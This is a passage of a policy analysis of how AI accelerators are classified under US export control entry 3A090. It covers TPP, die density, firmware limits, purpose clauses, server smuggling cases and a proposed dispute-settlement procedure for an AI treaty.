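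Makers also advertise a speed for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. On recent Nvidia chips this doubles the maximum speed if the model has zeros in a suitable pattern. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, twice the figure in the table. Under the bureau's notes, TPP counts only dense arithmetic, which includes multiplications by zero. An exporter who used the RTX 4090D's largest advertised number without reading the footnote would get a TPP of about 9,400 and classify the card wrongly.

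If a chip supports several number formats, the TPP that counts under the notes is the highest one. The RTX 4090 performs 330 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers when it also keeps the running total in 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 5,285. With a more precise 32-bit total, which AI developers often need for training, the speed halves. The bit length is still 16, because it depends only on the numbers being multiplied, so the TPP falls to 2,643. As a gaming card, the RTX 4090 would be outside the entry at that value, but the correct value is the higher one.

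Some formats have no obvious bit length. Nvidia's TF32 takes in numbers stored in 32 bits but uses only 19 of those bits in multiplication. Counting 19 or 32 bits makes no difference for the A800, because its ordinary 16-bit arithmetic already gives a TPP of 4,992. The choice could change the classification of a chip whose fastest mode used such a format. In December 2023 the bureau issued further guidance on calculating the parameters, according to Mondaq's *BIS Clarifies Notification And Licensing Requirements*, but it had no plans to publish a list of the chips eligible for the notification procedure.

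Die area is harder to assess when a package contains several dies. Suppose a maker has a die of 800 square millimeters with a TPP of 2,000. Sold alone for a data center, it has a density of 2.5 and falls outside the entry. Two of them in one package have the same density, but their combined TPP is 4,000, so the package matches 3A090.b.1. The maker could then add 1,000 square millimeters of logic dies that only move data. Their area counts only if they have non-planar transistors, in which case the density drops to 4,000 / 2,600, or about 1.54, and the package is outside the entry again. If they are made with an older process that uses planar transistors, the package stays controlled.

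A die that does no arithmetic could therefore determine how the whole package is classified. The technical notes do not define a logic die, so a maker and an official might disagree about whether a die that mostly holds fast temporary memory counts as one. The rotor-tube entry left a similar gap by not specifying what "diameter" meant, though apparently nobody exploited it. A chip designer has an incentive to look for such gaps before deciding what to build.

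### Limits set in firmware

A maker can slow a chip permanently by leaving processing units out of the design or by burning tiny fuses on the die to disable some of them. It can also limit the chip through firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware's basic operation. A chip slowed by firmware still has all its circuits, so different firmware might restore its full speed.

The entry's technical notes do not mention firmware, and the two standards for clock speed again lead to different results. A removable limit should not count if the maximum is what the circuits could theoretically do, but it does count if the maximum is what the maker claims in its brochure, because the brochure describes the slowed product. An exporter and a regulator could therefore cite the same notes in good faith to support different classifications.

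The aluminum entry avoided a similar problem by counting the strength an alloy could reach after heat treatment. An equivalent clause for chips would count the speed a chip could reach after any change a buyer could plausibly make. Deciding which changes are plausible would be difficult, because heat treatment is ordinary industrial work, whereas a chip's firmware may accept only updates digitally signed by the maker.

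Chipmakers have misjudged how secure such limits are. In 2021 Nvidia restricted the speed at which its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally released a test version of its driver that lifted the restriction on some systems. Such a mistake does little harm to a gaming company, but if a chip's export classification depended on the restriction, a similar release could quickly put units already abroad over the threshold.

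It therefore seems reasonable to treat burned fuses as a property of the chip and to be much more skeptical of firmware limits. A locked firmware limit might still deserve some weight if only the maker could lift it and the maker was under the regulator's jurisdiction. But the regulator would then rely on the maker's security as well as on the chip.

The January 2026 policy makes such changes harder to hide, because an applicant must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch or earlier shipments. It also covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared. A company that slowed a B200 to a TPP of 20,900 after that date would have to disclose the change, and the chip would probably not qualify.

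### What an inspector could check

A caliper and a tensile test were enough to classify the Iraqi tubes under the aluminum entry. An inspector could learn a good deal from examining an unfamiliar chip, but not everything the formula requires.

The markings on the package identify the model if they are genuine. X-rays can show how many dies the package contains and roughly how large they are. A laboratory would usually have to open the package to confirm the dies' area and see the processing units. It would have to cut through a die and examine it under an electron microscope to tell whether the transistors are non-planar. Cutting the die destroys the chip, so an inspector would do it only to a few samples. Software can also read a working chip's name, number of active cores and clock rate, but these values come from firmware that someone may have altered.

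A benchmark, a standard program that measures speed, can show that a chip is over the limit more easily than it can show that the chip is under it. If a chip performs enough dense 16-bit operations to produce a TPP of 4,900, its theoretical peak must be at least that high, so it is over the limit. A result of 4,000 doesn't show that the chip is under the limit, because a program that reached 80 percent of the peak would give that figure on a chip with a true TPP of 5,000. The inspector would need to know how close the program normally comes to the peak on that design, and would have to try several formats in case the chip is faster in another one.

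The maker knows the rest: how many operations each unit performs per clock cycle, the rated clock speed, which units it permanently disabled and what the firmware restricts. An independent engineer could work out some of this from the die, but only with much more time and equipment than examining the tubes required.

US rules already combine the manufacturer's own statements with independent checks. Under the January 2026 policy, a laboratory with no ties to the parties must test the chips in the United States before they are shipped to China. The laboratory confirms the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, memory capacity, and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. It may test a representative sample that it selects itself.

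Sampling works well if every chip in the shipment has the same design. It is weaker against a few substituted chips. If a fraction f of the chips differ from the description, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the chips had been substituted, a sample of 100 would include at least one substitute about 63 percent of the time. The laboratory would have to test 299 chips to raise that chance to 95 percent. Someone planning a substitution would also choose substitutes that were hard to tell from the original chips.

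Factories that make and package chips for other companies may not know a chip's speed. In January 2025 the bureau told them to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs under 3A090.a and is for data centers. A factory could overcome the presumption if an approved or authorized designer attested to the chip's TPP and performance density, or if the factory or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory could estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number its process fits into a square millimeter.

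For example, if a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, a die of 280 square millimeters has at most about 28 billion and passes. A die of 350 square millimeters gives 35 billion and fails this rough test, but the factory may then count the transistors more exactly from the design file. The test needs only information the factory already has, but it is crude and catches many gaming chips whose TPP would put them outside the entry. Chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory common in AI processors, get a higher limit of 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The printed text has no separate figure for 2028.

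A statement from the buyer was not enough. Bashir Ibrahim's letter about flanges and pulleys for cars shows why that rule is sensible. But accepting a designer's word still requires trusting the designer, and the bureau has become more selective about whose word it accepts. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule reduced the options for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight note that companies based in Israel, among other places, cannot become "authorized" and need full approval. Two chips with identical numbers may therefore be treated differently at the factory because different companies designed them.

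### Products designed around the line

Most products are easy to classify under both the aluminum entry and the chip entry. Anyone with the data sheet can classify an H100 in a minute. The main difference is why some products were close to a limit. The tubes were 6 millimeters over because their size came from a rocket designed by an Italian company, whereas Nvidia designed the A800, the H20 and the RTX 4090D to stay just under the limits in the rules.

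Designing a product to stay below a published limit is lawful, and a clear limit encourages it. Doing so does not show that the maker or its customers intend a forbidden use. But it makes the entry a poorer measure of what a chip can do, because designers cut what the formula counts and keep what it leaves out. They slowed the A800's exchange of data with other chips but kept its arithmetic speed. In the H20, they cut arithmetic speed but kept fast memory. Each time, the US government changed the measure or added another control.

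Regulators could respond by setting lower limits, but that would cover more ordinary products. They could also keep some discretion. Under the notification procedure, for instance, the bureau may still require a license for a chip whose numbers qualify, depending on the type, quantity, buyer and use. Discretion gives companies less reason to design chips to the limit, but it also removes some of the certainty that makes a numerical entry useful. The 2026 policy for China avoids part of this trade-off by applying only to products already on sale.

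A chip's total processing performance (TPP) doesn't show what the buyer will do with it. A hospital, a weather service and a weapons laboratory could all order the same H100s, so a match with the control list is little evidence of a weapons purpose (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The number of chips ordered may be better evidence, as the UN's drafters believed quantity was for centrifuge parts.

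The November 2026 rule requires a license for covered chips going to a data center that gives companies based in China or certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over linked sites. A mistake in measuring a single chip carries over into the total, so someone who wrongly used the H100's sparse speed would reach 12 million with about 380 chips.

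The bureau set a numerical limit on total computing power but made an exception based on use. Holland & Knight report that the license requirement does not apply to computing power supplied exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users. Whether the same number of the same chips needs a license may therefore depend on the software they run, and neither the chip's data sheet nor a benchmark can show what that software is.

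## Servers, modified cards and entries that depend on purpose

The RTX 4090D exceeds the density limit in 3A090.a.2 and falls outside the entry only because Nvidia sells it for gaming. Anyone classifying it therefore has to decide what kind of product it is, as well as check its speed and die area. Similar questions arise with assembled goods, such as a server that arrives without its AI chips or a workstation that holds four gaming cards.

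### What "designed or marketed" means

The exemption for gaming cards is a purpose clause in Note 2 to the entry. Under that note, the entry's two paragraphs on processors do not apply to items "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. This text is from *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, as of August 2026.

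A chip loses the exemption if it is either designed or marketed for servers. If its specifications met the entry's limits, a gaming chip that Nvidia began to advertise for servers would be covered, and so would a server chip that Nvidia sold to gamers.

The buyer's use of the chip does not matter under this wording. A university that fills a room with RTX 4090Ds to train language models has more or less built a data center, but the cards stay outside the entry because Nvidia did not design or market them for data centers. The answer might be different if Nvidia's salespeople had offered the cards for that room.

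A chip's purpose also matters above 4,800. Exporters of gaming chips above that level, such as the RTX 4090, may be able to use license exception NAC or ACA, which are not available for data-center chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100.

The entry does not define "designed or marketed," so an official has to weigh whatever evidence there is about the product. The table compares the RTX 4090D with the L20, a data-center card that Nvidia builds around the same die. The details come from Nvidia's product literature and license terms, except for the L20's TPP, which is calculated from its widely reported speed.

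| Evidence | RTX 4090D | L20 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised use | Gaming and creative work | Data centers |
| Driver license | Bars data-center deployment, except for blockchain work, under a term Nvidia added in 2017 | Allows data-center use |
| Cooling | Its own fans | No fans; the server blows air through it |
| Width | Usually three slots or more | Two slots |
| Memory | 24 gigabytes | 48 gigabytes |
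| TPP | 4,707 | About 1,912 |

The advertising and the license are the most direct evidence of how Nvidia markets the card, but Nvidia wrote both, and a maker that wanted the exemption could easily write something similar for a server chip. Cooling and width are harder to dismiss, because eight wide cards with their own fans are awkward to fit in one server, and a card without fans will overheat in most home computers. Display sockets are weaker evidence, because some of Nvidia's data-center cards have them too.

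Advertising a card for AI work does not determine whether the clause applies either, because the clause concerns data centers and Nvidia also promotes its gaming cards for running AI models on a home computer.

On this evidence the RTX 4090D is a gaming card and stays outside the entry, even when its owner uses it only for AI. The exemption is valuable to Nvidia because it lets the company sell a much faster card than the L20, its data-center chip. The L20 has a total processing performance of 1,912 and a performance density of about 3.1, just below the limit of 3.2 for data-center chips of that speed. The RTX 4090D uses the same kind of die and is almost two and a half times as fast.

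### Computers that contain listed chips

Entry 4A090 covers computers, related equipment, and electronic assemblies and components for them. Other entries have paragraphs ending in ".z" for goods that are already listed for another reason, such as encryption, and also contain a fast chip. According to Note 4 in the eCFR, all these classifications depend on "the incorporation of an integrated circuit" that meets the limits of 3A090. One such chip is enough, unless Note 2 exempts it.

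A workstation with four RTX 4090Ds is outside 4A090 because Note 2 exempts all four cards, and under Note 4 exempt cards cannot bring a workstation into the entry. That is true even though their combined TPP is 18,828, about a fifth more than an H100's. If the builder replaced one of them with an ordinary RTX 4090, which is too fast for the exemption, the workstation would match the entry.

This result makes some sense because the cards lack the fast direct links that Nvidia gives its server chips. Four of them are therefore a poor substitute for one H100 when a model is too large for a single card's memory.

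The control list does have an older measure that adds up the processors in a computer. Adjusted peak performance is

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ,

where R is each processor's speed in trillions of operations a second and W is a weighting of 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the type of processor. It counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientists use for simulations. An RTX 4090D manages about 1.15 trillion such operations a second, so even with the higher weighting the four cards come to about 4.1. Some of the list's controls on know-how for building fast computers begin at 24. The older measure therefore counts every card in the machine but ignores the short-number arithmetic that AI uses.

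A server built for eight H100s may leave the factory without them, with its ordinary processors, memory, fans and power supplies installed and eight places empty. It falls outside 4A090 because it incorporates no listed chip. The exporter should still check the ordinary processors against the limits in 3A090, because that entry covers more than graphics chips and some server processors now have circuits for AI arithmetic.

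H100s shipped separately are still controlled, since each one matches 3A090.a by itself. It is harder to classify a server and its H100s when they travel together in different crates. The notes to 3A090 have no rule for this, but the firearms entry treats a complete firearm in kit form as a firearm and gives a kit of parts the classification of its most restricted part. By the same reasoning, the crates hold a server that matches 4A090. The exporter needs a license either way, but the classification changes how many servers an inspector would count.

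Another entry exempts certain powerful magnets if they are parts of medical scanners. The magnets may arrive in separate shipments from different suppliers, as long as the export papers identify them as scanner parts. This rule helps honest exporters of scanners. A similar rule for servers could link an empty server to chips that arrived a month later.

The empty server is not on the list, but an order for one suggests that the buyer has the chips or expects to get them. Few others would pay for eight empty chip slots and power supplies that can deliver about ten kilowatts. Analysts of the Iraqi tubes had the reverse problem, because they had seen orders for possible rotors but none for the other centrifuge parts.

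### Disabled chips and rebuilt cards

A board with eight H100s matches 4A090 even if four are disabled, because one working chip is enough. If all eight are disabled, the match depends on whether anyone could restore them. The notes to the chip entry do not cover this case, but the rest of the control list offers two approaches.

The entry for certain semiconductor materials excludes anything whose functionality is "unalterably disabled." Another entry covers frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors in gas centrifuges and in ordinary factories. An exporter must consider both hardware and software limits when working out what a frequency changer can do. A separate entry controls software made to release performance that the maker has held back.

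The second approach would suit chips with firmware speed limits, because regulators could accept the limit and control the means of removing it. Without a matching control on unlocking software, regulators should probably treat chips as disabled only if they are physically disabled.

Workshops have rebuilt gaming cards for servers by moving their processors onto narrower boards with a single blower fan, so that several fit side by side. The rebuilt cards often have twice the memory. A rebuilt card with an RTX 4090 processor matches 3A090.a on speed alone. If the processor came from an RTX 4090D, the classification depends on whether the original manufacturer's or the workshop's design and marketing count.

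The rebuilt card probably matches 3A090.a.2. Its density of 7.7 is well above the limit, and a workshop that sells the card for servers is also marketing the chip on it for data centers. Note 2 does not limit the marketing to the original maker's. If the card does match, a new board and fan have changed the chip's classification even though the silicon is the same. One could argue against this that the entry lists integrated circuits, and that the circuit is still one that Nvidia designed for gaming.

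### Two prosecutions over servers

Two US criminal cases from 2026 involved alleged lies about where servers were going. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in March, prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others linked to the company. The indictment describes orders worth $2.5 billion from a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of the servers, which contained advanced Nvidia chips, went on to China.

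Officials described evidence that included fabricated documents and sham equipment shown to auditors. Super Micro was not a defendant and said the alleged conduct broke its policies. The executive, a co-founder of the company, pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

The second case came in October. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced a three-count indictment against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. NDTV Profit reports that prosecutors accuse him of giving US manufacturers false papers about the servers' final destination. Prosecutors cite a purchase order of about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips.

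These are accusations, and a court may reject them. Bringing either case didn't require a close reading of 3A090, because the H100 is plainly a listed chip. The disputed facts concern the customer and the country. A false destination, like Bashir Ibrahim's letter about car parts, reveals little about what the final buyer would do with the goods.

Commercial records can help with classification. The purchase order works out to about $281,000 a server, which is plausible for a machine with eight H100s and many times the price of an ordinary server. An official who saw that price on papers for general-purpose servers would have had good reason to open a crate. The allegation about sham equipment is also a reason for auditors to identify the chips inside the servers as well as count the boxes.

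### Why a chip reveals less than a tube

The rotor entry's phrase "especially designed or prepared" and the chip entry's "designed or marketed" refer to different people's decisions, despite their similar wording. Iraq chose the dimensions of its tubes, which partly reflected the rocket it had copied, so measuring a tube revealed something about the buyer's plans.

Nvidia designed the H100 for thousands of customers before most of them had ordered it, and a buyer can switch the chip from training a language model to forecasting the weather just by loading different software. Examining the chip can show which market Nvidia designed it for, which is all that Note 2 requires, but not what a particular buyer wants it for.

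The rotor clause was also narrower, covering only items for exclusively nuclear use. Hardly any AI chip could meet a comparable test of exclusively military use. The chip entry instead uses a broader category, data centers. Officials can tell from a product whether it is meant for data centers, but data centers serve hospitals and online shops as well as weapons laboratories.

The equipment around the chips reflects the buyer's own decisions. Training a large model requires many chips that must constantly exchange results, so the servers need a fast network. In Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server, for example, each chip has a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection. A buyer who uses a small model to answer users' questions can run many separate copies and needs much less network capacity between servers.

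The network is still only moderate evidence of training, because weather simulations also need fast links and large models may need them even when answering questions. If 95 percent of clusters built for training had such a network and 40 percent of those built for answering questions did (both numbers are invented), finding one would favor training over answering questions by about 2.4 to one. This is much weaker evidence than the match between the tubes and the rocket, which favored the rocket by twenty to one under the earlier assumptions.

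A site's electricity supply is better evidence of how many chips it can run. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. The threshold in the November 2026 rule, about 750 H100s, would fill 94 of these servers, which could draw nearly one megawatt before cooling. If an operator declared a hundred H100s and no other large equipment but had a five-megawatt supply, an inspector should ask what the extra power was for. There could be an innocent reason, since companies often build supply for later growth.

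The pattern of consumption over time can be evidence of how chips are used. A long training run tends to keep them busy day and night for weeks, while demand from users usually rises and falls with their waking hours. But operators can fill the quiet hours with other jobs, which makes the two patterns harder to tell apart.

Logs are the most direct evidence of how a cluster is used. The software that assigns work to the cluster can record who ran each job, how many chips it used and for how long. But the operator controls these records and could delete or alter them. They may also contain customers' secrets, so an honest operator has reasons to withhold them. An inspector could compare the logs with the electricity company's readings, much as the IAEA could have checked an Iraqi trader's files against a foreign supplier's. Even accurate logs may contain only a job's name and size, and a company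 can train a model for one purpose and later sell it for another.

Regulators have started to rely on such records. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new control can apply to chips already installed abroad. If a foreign data center starts providing restricted customers with more computing power than the rule allows, its operator needs authorization even though the chips have not moved. Exporters should keep records of the data center's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers. If the data center will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead.

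These records identify the customer, which is easier to establish than the customer's purpose. Governments may also collect physical evidence. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their graphics chip imports and power use. Officials could compare the two figures for a site without learning anything about its software.

### What a purpose clause keeps off the list

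Purpose is hard to establish, but if a regulator deleted Note 2 and relied on the numbers alone, the entry would cover at least one mid-range gaming card. Nvidia launched the RTX 4070 in 2023 at $599. It performs about 117 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 1,866, and its die measures about 295 square millimeters. Its performance density is therefore about 6.3, and without the purpose clause it would match 3A090.a.2, in the same paragraph as the H100.

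If the density limit covered gaming cards, officials would have to deal with ordinary home computers, and inspectors working from a similar declaration list would have to count them. Raising the limit would exempt the gaming cards, but also small data-center chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Both kinds of chip can have the same speed and size, so no limit on speed or density can separate them.

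The clause may also leave a gap in the new control on remote access. A data center could reach 12 million TPP with about 2,550 RTX 4090Ds, but under the August wording of Note 2 those cards would not be listed items, so the control would apparently not cover them. They would need more power and space than H100s and work less well together, but they could still run many smaller models.

Keeping the purpose clause seems the better choice, largely because it can exempt only chips below a performance ceiling of 4,800. A mistake about purpose can exempt an RTX 4090D or a rebuilt card, but not an H100, which is above the ceiling. The rotor entry had no such ceiling, so it did not cover even the strongest tube unless someone could show a nuclear purpose.

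## A procedure for settling classification disputes over AI hardware

Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute over the tubes. The US committee for such questions did not take it up in the weeks before the NIE, and Washington was free to reject the IAEA's finding. States that agreed to declare their AI chips would face similar disputes over rebuilt cards, disabled boards and unusual chip packages. They would need to decide beforehand who settles these disputes and how quickly.

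### How existing bodies classify goods

An exporter who is unsure whether a chip matches an entry on the US control list can ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A request can cover up to six items and must include technical specifications. The exporter must propose a classification and justify it using the parameters in the entry, or explain which ambiguities prevented them from doing so. BIS must answer within 14 calendar days. An exporter who wants to know whether a particular customer or use requires a license files a separate request for an advisory opinion, which BIS must answer within 30 days. Actual waiting times may exceed these legal deadlines.

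Keeping these requests apart lets engineers decide what a product is without judging the customer. When a purpose clause covers "specially designed" parts, an exporter can ask BIS to confirm that a part falls outside the clause if it performs the same as a part already outside it and differs only slightly in form or fit. The Commerce, State and Defense Departments must all agree, so doubt in any one of them can keep the part under control.

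*Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (United Nations, 2002) reproduces the UN's rules for reviewing contracts for Iraq, which gave the technical and political questions to different people. Experts from the IAEA and UNMOVIC had ten working days to decide whether a contract contained a listed item, and if it did, they had to explain why in writing. The supplier's government could ask them to reconsider if it provided new technical information, and their second decision was final. The Sanctions Committee then had ten working days to decide whether Iraq could have the item.

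The rules allowed at most eight weeks to process an application, or ten if the experts reconsidered, unless someone asked for more information. This included registration and the time for requesting a reconsideration. Iraq could not receive the listed item in the meantime, but the supplier could ship the rest of the contract. If the experts or the committee missed their deadline, the application counted as approved. These limits made stalling harder. Before these rules, any Council member could delay a contract indefinitely, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime*.

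The World Customs Organization (WCO) handles disputes between countries over the product codes that customs services use to set import duties. The WCO's *HS Dispute Settlement* gives the example of whether a smart watch is a communication device or a wristwatch. Anyone could take the watch apart to see what it contained, so the difficulty was in deciding which category it fit. A gaming card rebuilt for a server raises much the same difficulty.

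Under the WCO's *International Convention on the Harmonized Commodity Description and Coding System* (1983), countries in a classification dispute first negotiate. If they can't agree, they take the dispute to a committee that normally meets at least twice a year and gives each member one vote. Its recommendation binds them only if they agreed in advance to accept it. Any member can object to a classification decision within about two months and send it back to the next session, and the committee can re-examine a decision twice. With two sessions a year, objections can delay a decision by about a year.

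The Harmonized System Committee made 40 classification decisions at its September 2025 session (WCO, *Harmonized System Committee Concludes its 76th Session with Remarkable Outcomes*, 2025) and 66 at the session before (WCO, *HSC Provisionally Adopts the Recommendation for HS 2028 Amendments at 75th Session*). But a single objection suspends a decision for every member. The WCO (2000) recorded objections to five decisions from one session, including one from Europe about waffles.

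| Body | Who decides | Time allowed | If someone objects or fails to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Officials of one government | 14 days for a classification, 30 for an advisory opinion | No rule on silence in the deadlines |
| UN contract review | Experts on the match, Sanctions Committee on permission | Eight to ten weeks | Silence counts as approval |
| WCO committee | Member states, one vote each | Until the next session, plus about a year if members object twice | One objection suspends the decision |

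### What a draft AI treaty leaves open

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop states from developing AI far more capable than humans. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such AI as a threat to human survival. They still saw no political will for the treaty when they published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026.

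Article II defines AI chips as specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations," but adds that the term may include other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose. A gaming card might or might not meet that definition. A note in the article leaves a more precise definition to an annex.

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they rely on total computing power instead. Article V requires a state to declare any cluster with more than 16 times the capacity of an H100 (a TPP of 253,440). Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers can exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if someone has networked them to work together.

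This total avoids much of the trouble with purpose clauses. A home computer with one gaming card is far below it, while a room with 54 RTX 4090Ds is just above it, whether or not Nvidia designed or marketed them for data centers. Disputes could shift to where a cluster ends. Two halls on one campus might count as one place or two, since the definition gives no distance. The draft is clearer about disabled hardware, since a broken or surplus AI chip still counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

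The treaty is less clear about who settles a disagreement. Under Article XI, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, the complaint can go to an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The council may ask the treaty's technical body for documents, closed technical sessions and recommendations. But Article XI has no deadline for the council's decision, no rule for what happens to the hardware in the meantime, and no separate procedure for deciding whether a chip meets the definition.

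The technical body can propose new definitions, but either the United States or China can veto them. Its head can change the size limit for clusters immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The draft therefore leaves open how to settle a classification dispute when the two countries disagree.

### A proposed procedure

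The six steps in the table would address the failures in the tubes case. Steps marked "Proposal" have no model in the three classification bodies or the draft treaty.

| Step | What happened with the tubes | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Declare hardware by measured parameters, whatever its use | Diameter and strength settled the match with the aluminum entry | UN list for Iraq; Scher and colleagues |
| Make separate findings on match, use and breach | Officials treated a possible use as proof of a revived program | Partly the UN review and BIS |
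| Compare the item with every plausible product, including the ordinary one | The CIA's table omitted the rocket | Proposal |
| Have specialists test it under a protocol agreed beforehand | The CIA challenged its contractors' spin tests after an unwelcome result | Proposal |
| Publish dissent and confidence with each finding | The public NIE reduced expert dissent to "some" specialists | Proposal |
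| Fix deadlines and the item's status during the dispute | The argument ran for almost two years without a ruling | UN review; partly Scher and colleagues |

A state should also declare hardware whose classification is in doubt, with a note explaining why it thinks the entry doesn't apply. The declaration would not count as an admission that the entry applies. Declaring the hardware could help an honest state later. Iraq's 1996 declaration of its rocket and tubes became some of the best evidence that the new tubes were for rockets.

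A panel of specialists would then decide whether the item matched the entry and, in a separate finding, what the holder was probably using it for. The treaty's political council would decide whether the holder had broken a rule and what to do about it. Under Article II of the draft treaty, by contrast, unauthorized AI development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove a motive, which they may never be able to do. But a mistake in counting a program's computing operations could lead to an accusation of the most serious breach in the treaty.

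The accused state would name the ordinary product or use it claims, and the panel would have to include it in every comparison table. The panel would also record each adjustment it made to produce a match, so that readers could see when one explanation required much larger changes than another. Joe's version of the Zippe centrifuge, for instance, needed a much thinner wall, while the rocket needed only trimming and threading.

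Before testing anything, both sides would agree on how to choose samples, which laboratories would examine them, what result would count as a match, and what to do if the equipment failed. If the CIA and DOE had agreed on these points before the spin tests, they could still have argued about what a successful test meant, but it would have been harder to dismiss a failure afterward.

The panel would publish its own summary, so that no office could rewrite the findings for the public. The summary would state the panel's confidence in each finding, the dissenters' specialty, and the point on which they disagreed. A reader of such a summary in October 2002 would have learned that the government's main centrifuge specialists rejected the view that the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

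The panel could have 14 days to rule on whether the item matches the list entry and 30 to report on its use, both counted from the accused state's reply. These proposed periods follow BIS's deadlines. The UN's rule that silence means approval suited food and medicine, which people in Iraq needed quickly. A safer default for AI hardware would be to keep disputed chips under monitoring until the panel rules. The holder could keep using them for ordinary work, and the monitoring would not imply guilt.

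The treaty's members would also need to correct entries that had caused disputes. The Security Council initially planned to review its list before the end of each 180-day period. The customs codes change in five-year cycles, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *How industry engages on classification matters at the WCO* (2018). Chipmakers release new products much more often than every five years, so the UN's schedule is the better model.

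### A dispute over 5,000 accelerators

Suppose a treaty's declaration list uses the limits of 3A090.b.1. State A owns 5,000 accelerators built like the two-die package described earlier, each with a TPP of 4,000, except that the extra dies mostly store data. State A counts the extra dies as logic dies too. This puts the performance density at 1.54, just under the limit of 1.6, so State A does not declare the accelerators.

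State B says the storage dies don't count, and excluding them raises the density to 2.5. It also has an intercepted message suggesting that the accelerators are training a large model.

State A could have avoided much of the dispute by declaring the accelerators with a note about the dies. Under the limit on total TPP used by Scher and colleagues, it would have had to declare them regardless of die area if they were all in one data center. Their combined TPP is 20 million, equal to about 1,260 H100s and nearly 80 times the limit.

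Under the chip-by-chip list, the panel first checks whether the chips match the entry. It sets the intercepted message aside, because a chip has the same density whatever program it runs. The panel chooses packages at random by serial number, and two laboratories measure the dies and examine the transistors. If the transistors in the storage dies are planar, State B is right.

If the transistors are non-planar, the laboratories cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on the meaning of the undefined term "logic die." The panel should say that it is interpreting the entry, choose a reading and apply it to everyone from then on. If State A lost, it would have to declare the accelerators, but it would be unfair to punish it for a reasonable reading that it had adopted before the ruling.

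The intercepted message matters for the finding on use, but engineers may say "training" when they mean adapting an existing model, which usually takes much less computing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the panel initially puts the chance that State A is training a large model at 25 percent. It estimates that State B would have intercepted such a message 60 percent of the time if that were true and 15 percent of the time if it were not. The message is therefore four times as likely if State A is training a large model, which raises the odds from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of about 57 percent. That justifies a closer look but only weakly supports an accusation.

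The panel then compares large-scale training with the ordinary uses State A has named, such as weather forecasting and answering users' questions. It checks the job logs against the electricity supplier's records and examines the network between the servers. If the logs show many short jobs but power use stays constant for weeks, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

Time matters here because the accelerators can do a great deal of computing while the panel works. Each one can perform 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the whole cluster runs at 40 percent of its peak, a plausible rate for training, it performs 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and the cluster would reach that total in

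10²⁴ / (5 × 10¹⁷) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 23 days. State A could finish such a run before the panel's 30-day deadline, and could finish two during an eight-week review like the UN's.

While the dispute lasts, inspectors should therefore be able to see the list of jobs, and State A should need approval for any training run above 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues use that figure as the threshold for monitoring. The full cluster would reach it in about five and a half hours. State A could still forecast the weather and answer users' questions on it, because neither is a training run.

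If the treaty limits training as well as requiring declarations, the council could face four combinations.

| Do the accelerators match the entry? | Is State A training above the limit? | What the council could find |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No breach |
| No | Yes | A breach of the training limit only |
| Yes | No | A failure to declare, which State A can correct |
| Yes | Yes | A failure to declare and a breach of the training limit |

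State B could be wrong about the training but right about the declaration, or the reverse. The United States made the first kind of mistake in 2001, when it correctly objected to a shipment of aluminum tubes that broke the sanctions but misjudged what the tubes were for.

### How the procedure could fail

A powerful state could veto the panel or stall it. The draft treaty has this weakness because the Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. Article X makes no exception for a member whose site is under suspicion, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own site. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by letting both countries run their own verification and by requiring inspectors from both to approve larger training runs.

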